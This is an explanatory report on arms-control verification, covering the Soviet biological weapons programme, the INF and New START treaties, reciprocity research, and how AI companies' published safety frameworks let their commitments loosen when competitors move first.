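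National technical means could detect atmospheric nuclear tests and missile flights but were little use for verifying a ban on biological weapons. A building where anthrax is grown in a fermenter looks like any other from above, and even a visitor may struggle to tell the fermenter from one that makes vaccines or animal feed.

### Biopreparat

The Soviet Union began making biological weapons in 1928, fifteen years before the United States. By the late 1960s the work was going badly. The agronomist Trofim Lysenko had persuaded Stalin and then Khrushchev to suppress modern genetics, and Soviet microbiology had not recovered. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) cites one scientist from the programme who claimed that the military command had considered closing it.

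Instead, the Communist Party's Central Committee approved a massive expansion at the end of 1971, a little over three months before the Soviet Union signed the convention. The new programme was to use genetic engineering, then just emerging in the West, to make germs deadlier, hardier or resistant to antibiotics.

Much of the work went to a new organisation called Biopreparat, which answered to a directorate of the armed forces' General Staff. Officially it was a civilian enterprise, and the large Soviet industry that made drugs and dietary supplements gave it a plausible cover. The ministries of defence, agriculture and health ran other parts of the programme.

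The fullest account of the Soviet programme is a history that Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas published in 2012, based largely on interviews with former weapons scientists. The book gives a figure of 65,000 scientists, engineers and support staff, according to Strategic Studies Quarterly's review, *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities, as well as a test site on an island in the Aral Sea. By 1990 the programme had tested 13 agents and their delivery systems, but its stockpiled weapons still contained conventional strains that had not been genetically modified.

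Seven or eight of the plants were kept for mobilisation. If war with the United States seemed likely, they could start producing thousands of tons of germs within a year of the order. This gave the Soviet Union a breakout capacity without having to store enormous quantities in peacetime.

Bombers could spray germs or drop small bombs filled with them, but Alaska was the only part of the United States they could reach. Leitenberg found no evidence for reports of a biological warhead on an intercontinental missile. The likely targets were Western Europe and China.

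### Why Soviet leaders cheated

Russia still keeps the documents on the decision secret. Most of what outsiders know comes from Biopreparat scientists, who lacked the clearance to follow high-level debates and often repeated what military colleagues had told them. Even good explanations of Soviet motives therefore rest on limited evidence.

One explanation is that Soviet leaders did not believe the United States had stopped. The KGB told scientists in the secret laboratories that American weapons work was continuing and that their country had to keep up. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, toured former American weapons laboratories that were about to become cancer research centres and complained that the visit was superficial. Some American behaviour invited suspicion. Nixon's order allowed certain offensive research, and in 1975 a Senate committee revealed that a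 CIA official had defied the order by keeping about 11 grams of shellfish toxin.

There is good evidence that many people inside the programme heard this story, and some believed it. It is much less clear that the leadership believed it. Senior intelligence officers saw the raw reports and, in Zilinskas's view, must have known that the American programme was over. Soviet intelligence never identified a location in the United States for the supposed weapons work.

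A related explanation is that the United States planted the idea. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed the Soviet Union false information about American chemical and biological research. After Nixon's announcement, they used a double agent to tell the Soviets that the United States was still secretly making biological weapons. The National Security Council and the CIA learned of this only in early 1971, and the messages stopped by the middle of that year.

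The deception was reckless, but nobody has shown that it had much effect on the Soviet program. The messages arrived while Soviet officials were deciding whether to expand, but there is little other evidence. According to the 2012 history, as quoted in Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012), the deception "may have led" to the great expansion of Soviet anthrax work. Two years later Leitenberg, a leading authority who had co-written the history, concluded from the interviews that the operation had not affected the decision to violate the convention. He also noted that Central Committee papers from 1986 to 1992 never mention it. That omission proves little, since the committee wrote the papers some fifteen years after the event.

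Bureaucratic interest is the best-supported explanation. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo, wanted money to rebuild Soviet biology after Lysenko. He reportedly wrote to the Central Committee in 1970 or early 1971 urging it to use the new genetics for weapons. He is said to have remarked that nobody would pay for ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". His ally was General Yefim Smirnov, who had run the military side of the programme since the 1950s and needed an answer to colleagues who thought nuclear weapons had made the programme pointless.

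Former weapons scientists agreed almost unanimously that Ovchinnikov's influence had been decisive, and several added that he had no personal interest in germ warfare. The details, however, are second-hand. The description of his memorandum comes from a defector who had never read it, and the remark about drugs may be apocryphal. Still, Ovchinnikov and Smirnov both had clear motives, and Brezhnev usually left military decisions to the generals.

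These explanations fit together, because claims about a hidden American programme were the best argument Ovchinnikov and Smirnov had, and nobody in the Politburo could contradict them. Zilinskas also lists the low risk of discovery among the reasons for the decision, and the lack of inspectors clearly helped keep that risk low.

### How the secret came out

In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military production plant in the city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and drifted over a residential district and the villages beyond it. At least 66 people died. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and gave the same explanation when the United States raised the outbreak in 1980. Some American scientists found it plausible. The US government then damaged its credibility by accusing Soviet allies of spraying toxins in South-East Asia. Samples of the supposed toxin, known as "yellow rain",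 turned out to consist largely of bee droppings.

The dispute about Sverdlovsk ended only when outsiders could visit. In 1992 and 1993 the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson and colleagues found that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip running downwind from the military compound on 2 April 1979.

By then defectors had exposed the wider programme. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of Biopreparat's main institutes, fled to Britain in 1989. British and American leaders, ministers and ambassadors raised the matter with Gorbachev and his foreign minister up to fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991. Gorbachev denied the programme existed, although Politburo papers show he knew about it. He was losing control of the country at the time, and his officers habitually lied to him.

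More than fourteen years passed between the convention's entry into force and Pasechnik's defection. If cheating took that long to detect, the threat of retaliation would deter only a government that valued next year's payoff at least 95 percent as much as this year's, given the payoffs in the first section's example and one-year periods. Even this assumes full retaliation after discovery, and the United States did not want to restart its own programme.

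The two sides began visiting each other's sites in 1991. In January, Western experts visited four Biopreparat sites and found test chambers and production equipment that were hard to explain as civilian. In December, a Soviet team that included Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, toured American sites. Alibek, who defected in 1992, later wrote that the trip convinced him the American weapons programme had ended.

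In 1992 Yeltsin admitted that the Soviet Union had run an offensive programme and that the work had continued until that March. He promised to end it but left the officers responsible in their jobs. After more defections, the United States and Britain concluded that the work was still going on, and in September they pressed Russia into signing a joint statement that provided for mutual visits, first to civilian sites and later to military ones.

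Teams visited civilian sites in 1993 and 1994. The sites Russian inspectors chose included a plant in Indiana that the US Army had built during the Second World War to make anthrax weapons and that now belonged to the drug company Pfizer. The visits then stalled over access to military laboratories. Russia insisted on equal access to Western facilities, while the United States and Britain thought the country that had just admitted cheating should open up first. Leitenberg blames Russian negotiators for causing the talks to fail by 1996. The Russian defence ministry's three main laboratories stayed closed, and under Putin the government went back to saying that all the Soviet work had been defensive.

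Foreign funding achieved more than the right to inspect did. The United States and the European Union paid to convert Biopreparat and agriculture ministry sites to civilian work, and the foreigners who came with the money could see what the laboratories were doing. The defence ministry did not need outside funds in the same way.

### The protocol of 2001 and the talks of 2026

From 1995 the convention's members negotiated a protocol that would have added checks. The 2001 draft, some 200 pages long, would have required states to declare their defence programmes, high-security laboratories and certain other facilities. A new international organisation would have paid short visits to randomly chosen declared sites and could have investigated suspected violations anywhere.

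In July 2001 the George W. Bush administration rejected the protocol. American officials argued that it would not catch a determined cheat, because the same equipment serves legal and illegal work and a violator could hide a small plant or clean it before inspectors arrived. They also said that visits would put the secrets of American biodefence and drug companies at risk, and that the protocol might weaken export controls. At a conference that December the United States tried to end the negotiating group's mandate, and the talks have not resumed in that form.

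The objection about exposure was the same one the Soviet Union had made to nuclear inspections, and it was more than a pretext. In September 2001 The New York Times revealed that American agencies had built a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet and a small production plant made from commercial parts, and had planned to make a more dangerous strain of anthrax. The government called all this defensive, but a foreign inspector might have disagreed, since whether such work is legal under the convention depends on its purpose.

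The argument that the protocol would have missed cheats is weaker. Inspections can deter cheating even if they are not certain to find it, as Herter had said about nuclear tests. A small secret laboratory might well have escaped detection. But a programme with 65,000 staff would have had to file false declarations for dozens of sites and receive visitors at some of them, and the visits of 1991 suggest that experts would have noticed something. Pasechnik had told those experts where to look, though, and inspectors on random visits would not have had that help.

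The convention's members put verification back on the agenda in 2022, when they set up a working group to strengthen the treaty. The group, which decides by consensus, failed to adopt its final report in December 2025 (Guthrie, 2025) and continued its work into 2026. CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) reported that delegates had agreed, at least informally, on 93.5 percent of the text by the end of the August session.

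The figure overstates progress on verification. Delegates mostly agreed on which topics further discussions might cover. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that they had still not settled whether any resulting arrangements could be legally binding, a point on which the United States raised questions. Those discussions would take place in another working group, so even complete success would bring no inspectors soon. Russia and Iran had objected to parts of the draft at recent sessions. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reports that members also disagree about issues largely unrelated to verification, such as how far states may restrict exports of biological materials.

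The group's last scheduled session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding".

### What American restraint cost and gained

The United States lost little military strength by giving up its biological weapons. Soviet biological weapons could barely reach American territory, and the US nuclear arsenal remained as a deterrent. The Soviet weapons mainly threatened Western Europe and China. Zilinskas thinks NATO countries would have been poorly prepared for germs aimed at their livestock and crops, but better defences would have helped them more than an American stock of anthrax. The renunciation did harm mainly because the treaty that followed made it easier to assume the threat had gone.

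If the United States had continued its programme for another twenty years, it would have given Soviet designers more to copy. According to Leitenberg, almost every line of Soviet research after 1972 followed something already visible in the American programme before 1969, and Soviet designers apparently copied American bomblets from carelessly published reports.

The gain is harder to measure. Biological weapons did not become widespread in the following half-century, and CBW Events gives the convention much of the credit. But Iraq and South Africa broke the ban with secret programmes in the 1980s, and many governments may have avoided the weapons for the same military reasons as Nixon. Still, a treaty would have been much harder to agree on if the United States had kept its own weapons. The treaty also gave Britain and the United States a legal basis for confronting Gorbachev and Yeltsin,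 which helped to break up Biopreparat even though the military laboratories stayed closed to outsiders.

American restraint probably came closer to influencing Moscow than the outcome suggests. In the late 1960s some Soviet officers already wanted to give up biological weapons, and Nixon's decision supported their case. But Smirnov could reply that the Americans had merely hidden their programme. The United States could have given these officers better evidence by inviting Soviet scientists into its laboratories early. Petrovsky did not visit until about eight months after the Central Committee approved the expansion.

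## American and Russian arms limits, with and without inspectors

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspectors, and it took defectors to expose the Soviet programme. By 1988 the two countries were letting each other's officers into missile bases. In 1991 they began withdrawing thousands of weapons without a treaty or checks. Restraint worked for a time both with and without inspections, but the treaties with inspections have ended, and since 5 February 2026 no treaty has limited the two largest nuclear arsenals.

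### The 1987 treaty and its inspectors

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty grew out of an arms race in Europe. In the 1970s the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads that could reach any Western European capital. NATO responded in 1979 with a plan to station 572 American missiles in Europe unless talks made them unnecessary. Reagan and Gorbachev signed the treaty on 8 December 1987. It banned all ground-launched ballistic and cruise missiles, nuclear or conventional, with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. It did not cover missiles on ships and aircraft, which suited the United States. By the deadline of 1 June 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846.

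A complete ban is easier to check than a numerical limit, because a single banned missile proves a violation. Each side declared its bases and stocks. Inspectors confirmed the figures, watched the missiles being destroyed and returned to check that the bases had closed. They could also visit declared sites at short notice, up to 20 times a year at first and 10 by the end. Each side also kept inspectors at the gates of one of the other's missile plants for 13 years. The Soviet plant, at Votkinsk, still made a permitted intercontinental missile with a stage much like one in the banned SS-20, so the Americans could X-ray what left the plant.

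Inspectors had no right to search outside declared sites. In 1990 East Germany disclosed that it had SS-23 missiles, a type the Soviet Union had agreed to destroy, and Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria turned out to have them too. Moscow said it had handed over the missiles before signing the treaty. Inspectors visiting declared Soviet bases could not have found them.

### A missile developed after the inspectors left

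The ban was permanent, but the inspections ended on 31 May 2001. Russia later developed a ground-launched cruise missile, the 9M729. According to an American account from November 2018, it did so by exploiting a treaty exception that let either side test sea-launched and air-launched missiles from a fixed launcher on land. Russia first flew the 9M729 well beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, then flew the same missile over shorter distances from a mobile one. Together, these tests let Russia develop a banned weapon through flights that could each appear legal.

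The United States raised the matter privately in 2013 and publicly accused Russia in 2014. Russia said the missile could fly only 480 kilometres. In January 2019 it displayed a launcher and a missile container near Moscow, but American officials stayed away because a parked launcher shows little about range. Russia also had complaints, chiefly that an American missile-defence site in Romania used a type of launcher that ships use to fire cruise missiles.

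Inspectors would probably not have settled the argument, because a missile's range is measured in flight, and the United States was already watching the flights with its own instruments. But it did not want to reveal how it knew, so for years other countries largely had to take its word. Regular visits might at least have shown where Russia was basing the missile. The American charge looks stronger now. In October 2025 Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, confirmed to Reuters that Russia had used the 9M729 against Ukraine. A second senior official, whom Reuters did not name, said Russia had launched it 23 times since August, and Ukrainian officials said one missile had flown more than 1,200 kilometres.

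On 12 October 2018, Sokov and Potter (2018) warned in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, 1991-1992* that the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty was increasingly likely to collapse "under the weight of mutual accusations of noncompliance". Eight days later, President Trump announced that the United States would leave it. The treaty ended on 2 August 2019, and 16 days later the United States flew a ground-launched cruise missile of its own more than 500 kilometres in a test.

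Russia's violation gave the United States legal grounds to leave the treaty, but China was also a reason. China had never signed, and in 2017 the American commander in the Pacific told Congress that the treaty would have banned more than 90 percent of China's land-based missiles. The United States might therefore have become dissatisfied with the treaty even if Russia had complied.

In February 2019 Putin promised that Russia would not deploy such missiles in any region until American ones appeared there. NATO dismissed the pledge, saying Russia had already deployed the 9M729. In 2020 Putin offered to keep the missile out of European Russia and suggested mutual inspections, but NATO was not persuaded. In April 2024 the United States took a new launcher to the Philippines for exercises, and in July it announced that it would station long-range missiles in Germany. In November Russia fired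 a new intermediate-range missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. On 4 August 2025 the Russian foreign ministry said that American deployments had removed the conditions for the pledge and that Russia no longer considered itself bound by it.

The pledge probably never restrained much. It covered a missile whose true range Russia denied, and the two sides had never agreed on what would count as a first deployment. But it gave Russia a ready justification once American launchers began to move.

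### Eight days in the autumn of 1991

On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy all its nuclear artillery shells and the warheads of its short-range ground-launched missiles, about 2,150 weapons in all. The United States would also take short-range nuclear weapons off its ships and attack submarines. He called on the Soviet Union to do the same.

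Gorbachev answered eight days later, in the speech that also began his second testing pause. He promised to destroy the Soviet army's nuclear shells, mines and short-range missile warheads, to clear short-range weapons off Soviet ships and to move air-defence warheads into central storage. In January 1992 Yeltsin, now president of an independent Russia, confirmed these promises and added that Russia would destroy half of its air-defence warheads, half of its short-range weapons for aircraft and a third of those from ships. Specialists call the exchange the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives.

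Speed mattered because the Soviet Union was falling apart. Hardliners had tried to overthrow Gorbachev in August, and republics that were about to become independent had short-range nuclear weapons on their soil that were small enough to steal or seize. The START treaty on long-range weapons, signed that July, had taken nine years to negotiate. A treaty on short-range weapons would have been harder to negotiate because inspectors would have had to enter warhead stores, which neither military wanted. By May 1992, less than five months after the Soviet Union dissolved, Russia had brought all the short-range weapons back from the other republics.

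As in Osgood's method, Bush announced his steps publicly and invited a response, but he did not start small. The initiatives worked largely because each side already had reasons to do what the other wanted. Bush could take a large first step because the weapons had lost most of their purpose. American planners had meant to use them against a Warsaw Pact invasion of Western Europe, and the pact had dissolved in July. The American move gave Gorbachev a way to bring vulnerable weapons under control without appearing to disarm alone.

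The two governments never exchanged figures for how many weapons they had at the start. Estimates of the Soviet short-range stockpile in 1991 run from about 12,000 warheads to nearly 22,000, so outsiders cannot work out whether Russia destroyed the fractions Yeltsin promised. In 2004 an American official said Russia had not kept all its commitments, and the Russian government replied that the commitments had been gestures of goodwill, not obligations. In 2020 the State Department also concluded that Russia was falling short of them, in particular by keeping nuclear warheads for its ground forces.

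By American estimates, Russia now has between 1,000 and 2,000 short-range warheads and the United States has about 200. Russia evidently removed a very large number, even if it broke part of its promise. But the remaining warheads are unverified and have become an obstacle to new agreements. In February 2026 DiNanno said Russia's lead in these weapons put the United States at an "intolerable disadvantage", and criticised New START, the last treaty on long-range forces, for leaving them out.

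### How often great powers returned a favour

The exchange of 1991 might have been a lucky exception. In *Three-Way Street*, Goldstein and Freeman (1990) looked for a general pattern in how the United States, the Soviet Union and China treated one another between 1948 and 1989. They used three sets of events data, which researchers compile by scoring reported government statements and actions on a scale from hostile to cooperative. Adding up the scores for each period, such as a month, shows how one country's treatment of another changed over time.

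Their main statistical tool was vector autoregression, which predicts each country's behaviour from its own past behaviour and that of the others. For two countries, with U for American behaviour towards the Soviet Union, S for Soviet behaviour towards the United States and t for the period, one equation is

U_t = a + b₁U_(t−1) + b₂U_(t−2) + … + c₁S_(t−1) + c₂S_(t−2) + … + error

The b terms measure a government's tendency to carry on as before, and the c terms measure reciprocity. If past Soviet behaviour helps predict American behaviour after the equation accounts for American habits, the United States was probably responding to the Soviet Union. A second equation does the same for the Soviet Union, and the full system adds China.

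Suppose, with invented numbers, that b₁ is 0.4, c₁ is 0.3 and the other terms are zero. A single Soviet gesture worth 10 points raises American cooperation by 3 points in the next period, and habit carries 1.2 of those points into the following one. Any Soviet response to the American response would add to the effect.

Goldstein and Freeman found that the United States, the Soviet Union and China responded to one another, and that relations improved in a pattern of two steps forward and one step back. They closely studied six initiatives, including Nixon's visit to China in 1972 and Gorbachev's testing pause of 1985. Their later article, *U.S.-Soviet-Chinese Relations* (1991), described each country's behaviour as a fairly stable mixture of bureaucratic routine and reciprocity. The countries therefore did react to one another, as McNamara had argued, but each was also under pressure to continue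 what it was already doing.

In *Great-Power Cooperation Under Conditions of Limited Reciprocity*, Goldstein (1995) built a formal model from the book's results. In the model, even partial reciprocity could create the conditions for cooperation under several kinds of payoff, with realistic levels of patience.

This supports Osgood's view that a friendly step tends to draw some response. It gives less reason to expect that a particular government will respond or that the response will last. Other statistical research found that the United States became much less likely to answer conciliatory Soviet moves in the 1980s, which fits its refusal to join Gorbachev's pause. Governments also reciprocate hostile acts, which can sustain a feud. *Reciprocity, Triangularity, and Cooperation in the Middle East, 1979-97* (Goldstein, Pevehouse and colleagues, 2001) applied the method to 12 pairs of countries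 and found reciprocity in nearly all of them, including between bitter enemies, but it did not predict whether relations would improve. The paper concluded that lasting cooperation needed either reciprocity or a response to American influence, and that even both might not be enough.

The method is particularly limited for arms control because events data record only what governments did in view of reporters. Both warm speeches and dismantled missiles can raise the score. A government that reciprocated in public while cheating in secret, as the Soviet Union did with biological weapons, would look cooperative.

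### Counting warheads under New START

New START came into force on 5 February 2011. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, it limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers. It also limited each side to 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not, so that neither could keep a large reserve for quickly exceeding the limits on deployed weapons.

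The two countries gave each other a database of their forces and kept it up to date with notifications. Every missile and bomber had a unique identifier, and Russia gave 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuelled missile left Votkinsk. Each side could make 18 inspections a year, ten of them at operating bases, where inspectors could choose a missile at short notice and count its warheads. The host could cover the warheads, provided the number was still obvious. This eased the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe, since the inspectors learned how many warheads there were but little about their design.

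The treaty also avoided some inspections. It banned both sides from converting missile-defence silos to hold offensive missiles, or the other way round. If it had allowed conversion, Russian inspectors would have needed to look inside American missile-defence silos, but under the ban they had no right to.

Ten inspections a year can't cover a force of several hundred missiles, but they don't need to. If inspectors choose missiles at random, and a cheat has put extra warheads on a share p of them, the chance of finding at least one in n inspections is 1 − (1 − p)^n:

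| Share of missiles with extra warheads | Ten inspections (one year) | Thirty inspections (three years) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 26% |
| 5% | 40% | 79% |
| 10% | 65% | 96% |

Inspections would soon have revealed a large build-up but could have missed a few extra warheads for years. The actual odds of detection depended on how well inspectors chose what to inspect and whether they used all ten visits to check missiles.

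Inspection also made intelligence more precise. Michael Elliott, who represented the Joint Chiefs of Staff in the negotiations, told the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* that without inspections a narrow estimate of Russian forces would widen into a range of possibilities. Commanders would then become more cautious and ask for more weapons. On this argument, losing inspectors could restart a race even if neither side had cheated, because each would prepare for the largest force the other might have.

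### From suspension to expiry

The inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia formally refused to readmit inspectors in August 2022, and on 21 February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty but promised to stay within its limits. He complained that Western countries had helped Ukraine attack Russian bomber bases and now wanted to inspect them.

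Inspectors learn about the bases they visit, so the complaint was partly reasonable in wartime. But Russia also wanted to use the treaty as leverage. It said it would return only if the United States stopped supporting Ukraine, and that future talks would have to cover British and French weapons, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*.

In March 2023 Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said Russia had stopped all exchanges of information under the treaty (Isachenkov, 2023, *Russia stops sharing missile test info with US, opens drills*). The United States then withheld its own data, but the two countries continued to exchange basic notices of missile launches under an older agreement.

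For the last three years of the treaty, each side therefore relied on its own satellites and other instruments. American analysts saw no large Russian build-up. They judged that Russia was probably near the warhead limit for much of 2024 and may have exceeded it by a small number for part of the year. This was a respectable result without inspections, but it left some uncertainty. With inspections, inspectors could have counted the warheads on particular missiles, and Russia could have disputed the finding in the treaty's consultative commission. Even so, the table above suggests that inspectors would probably have missed a few extra warheads too.

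On 22 September 2025 Putin offered to keep to New START's central limits for a year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. The offer did not include verification. Trump told a reporter in October that it sounded like a good idea, but his government never formally replied, according to *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (Liang, 2026). As the treaty was expiring, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that a deal had to include China because of its "vast and rapidly growing stockpile" (quoted in Sobhan, 2026, *New START*). A month earlier Trump had said he would make a deal with Russia alone.

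New START expired on 5 February 2026. That day, Trump wrote that the United States should work on a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty" instead of extending the old one. Axios reported that negotiators in Abu Dhabi had discussed keeping the limits informally for six months while they started talks. Putin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, confirmed the discussions, but American officials did not, and neither president announced a deal.

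### What a conditional promise can cover

On 11 February the Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, told parliament that Russia would observe the old limits "only as long as the United States does not exceed" them. He said he had reason to believe the United States was in no hurry to exceed them. The United States has made no such promise. In Geneva, DiNanno said it was ready to expand and diversify its forces if the president ordered it, according to the Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next?* (2026).

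Both sides could add warheads without building any new missiles or bombers. The Federation of American Scientists estimate the possible increases as follows:

| | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based missiles | up to 400, taking years in part | about 400 |
| Submarines | 400 to 500, over many months | 200 to 300 |
| Bombers | up to 800, starting within days or weeks | hundreds, fairly quickly |

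Loading the bombers would be the fastest way to add warheads, but New START barely limited it. The treaty counted each bomber as one warhead however many it could carry, because both sides normally kept the weapons in storage. Missiles are slower to load, and satellites cannot see how many warheads are inside them. Russia would therefore struggle to tell whether the United States was meeting Lavrov's condition. Congress has also provided $62 million to reopen submarine missile tubes that the navy closed to comply with the treaty. That work would be easier to notice and might give Russia a reason to drop its promise.

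Supporters of an American increase point mainly to China. Austin Long, a former Pentagon official, favours a modest addition because the growing Chinese force gives American planners more targets to cover. Jane Vaynman, who co-wrote the inspection model, doubts this would help for long, since Russia and China could respond with their own increases. Rose Gottemoeller, the chief American negotiator of New START, warned senators that Russia could quickly pull ahead if both countries started adding warheads.

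Gottemoeller's point makes the American silence hard to justify on military grounds. Keeping the limits for a year would have put the United States at little disadvantage, because most of its increases would take many months and it could have prepared for them in the meantime. Accepting an unverified offer would have carried some risk of Russian cheating, but Russia is no easier to monitor without the deal. Refusing kept up the pressure for a treaty that includes China and short-range weapons, though including either was no closer by the end of the year.

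Moscow's tone hardened over the summer. In July, according to the business daily Vedomosti, Ryabkov said that Washington had chosen an arms race by refusing to keep the limits voluntarily. In August the newspaper Kommersant reported that the United States still wanted a better agreement that included China, and that Moscow saw no point in making further proposals. As of early December 2026, there were no public reports that the United States had loaded extra warheads, though outsiders might not know if it had.

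A new treaty with inspectors looks unlikely soon. The Federation of American Scientists describes a substitute in which states would use national or commercial satellites to count missile launchers and track bombers. This might support a limit on launchers, but it would not show how many warheads each missile carried. Under the expired treaty, each side had also promised not to interfere with the other's satellites. Without that promise, analysts would have more reason to fear an attack if an early-warning satellite failed.

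On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reported that they gave no timetable and announced no arms-control talks. China still refuses three-way reductions because its arsenal is much smaller than theirs. The day after the summit, according to the state news agency RIA Novosti, Ryabkov said that it might become a starting point, but that there were no grounds to expect formal negotiations with the United States alone or with China as well.

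## AI company safety rules that loosen when a rival moves first

The leading AI companies publish safety frameworks, largely voluntary documents that list the capabilities that would make a model dangerous and the safeguards each one requires. In several of these frameworks, a company's duties depend on what its competitors do, much as Russia has promised to keep the old warhead limits only as long as the United States does.

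The 1992 American law on nuclear testing contained a similar condition. Seismometers can detect a nuclear explosion, but a company that wants to use one of these clauses must judge a competitor's model and its safeguards, much of which it cannot see.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

In its Charter of April 2018, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before it did, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. AGI here means systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. A typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years. OpenAI made this promise, its first rule about rivals, because it worried that the last stage of AGI work would leave no time for safety.

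The Charter left the details to case-by-case agreements. It assigned no one to decide whether a rival qualified, and it did not require OpenAI to explain a decision that none did. There is no public record of OpenAI invoking the pledge. To do so, it would have to conclude that a competitor was both ahead and trustworthy, which few companies are likely to admit.

Google DeepMind argued in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework that some safeguards do society little good unless all the relevant developers apply them. It warned that its own adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It did not specify how many others, who would decide, or whether it would announce a change. The company revised the framework that September. It has not publicly cited competitors' conduct as grounds for dropping a safeguard, but the February wording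 would have let it drop one for that reason without announcing it.

In April 2025, OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework, which governs how it handles severe risks. Under a new clause, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm that the risks have changed, publicly acknowledge that it is adjusting its requirements, and determine that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. OpenAI's leadership makes the decision, with advice from an internal safety group and oversight from a board committee.

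The clause still appears to be in force. In 2026, OpenAI described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, in a separate document on complying with Californian and European law. There is no public record of an adjustment under the clause, and there should be one if the clause had been properly used, because OpenAI must acknowledge any adjustment.

Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the clause as soon as it appeared. Its conditions are stricter than a bare right to match a rival, but OpenAI judges whether it has met them. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a review, makes the more basic complaint that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because it is vague about how sure the company must be that its safeguards work. If so, OpenAI could relax its standards in practice without invoking the clause.

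### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic began with a firmer promise. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 tied each level of AI capability to a set of safeguards. The company said, in a passage reproduced in PC Gamer, that this "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety work fell behind. Anthropic kept the commitment in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), where it promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protection.

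Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy containing its promise to pause, and it had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not keep similar ones. But it had presented dropping them as an exception, and many readers took the promise as binding.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the pause commitment. One executive told Time that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of other companies from what it recommends for the whole industry. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, notes that the industry recommendations include RAND Security Level 4, a demanding standard for protecting models from theft, and that Anthropic did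 not lower any safeguard already in place.

The latest published text is Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July. An appendix sets out what the company owes in three situations:

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| It has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor is close | Delay development and deployment as needed until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
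| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, has contained the risk | Match or exceed their overall protection, and delay as needed until it does |
| A competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

The table leaves out the case that worries people most, in which a careless competitor is close behind Anthropic or ahead of it. Anthropic then has no duty to delay. It also has none if it cannot tell how careful its competitors are, because the first two commitments require clear or strong evidence. The duty to delay therefore lapses when a careless rival catches up, but no clause in the policy lowers safeguards after a rival's release. In April Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought appropriate.

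Anthropic's chief executive and its responsible scaling officer, who oversees the policy, normally decide whether to go ahead. If the company judges the industry's overall risk to be high but proceeds partly because its own models add little to that risk, it must also publish how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how much that comparison affected the decision, what benefits it expects and what it has done to encourage regulation. If its small contribution to the risk is a major reason for proceeding, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect the company's public mission, must both approve.

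These disclosure duties are stronger than OpenAI's, though Anthropic can redact sensitive parts of its reports. The trust may also be a weaker check than it looks. Zvi Mowshowitz concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), a commentary on the company's share prospectus, that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

Anthropic wrote in the July policy that the situation it feared, in which careful developers pause while careless ones continue, "has not yet arisen". In August it judged the catastrophic risk from automated research by its July models to be low. METR, an outside evaluator, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). On that subject, at least, Anthropic did not need to argue that competitors were just as dangerous.

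The delay commitments could matter soon. A model counts as highly capable once Anthropic concludes that it crosses the policy's threshold for automated AI research. The threshold is crossed if AI does the work of all the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles, plausibly in large part because of automation. If more computing power and better algorithms multiply the effective scale of training by 9 in a normal year, they would multiply it by 81 in a year at double pace.

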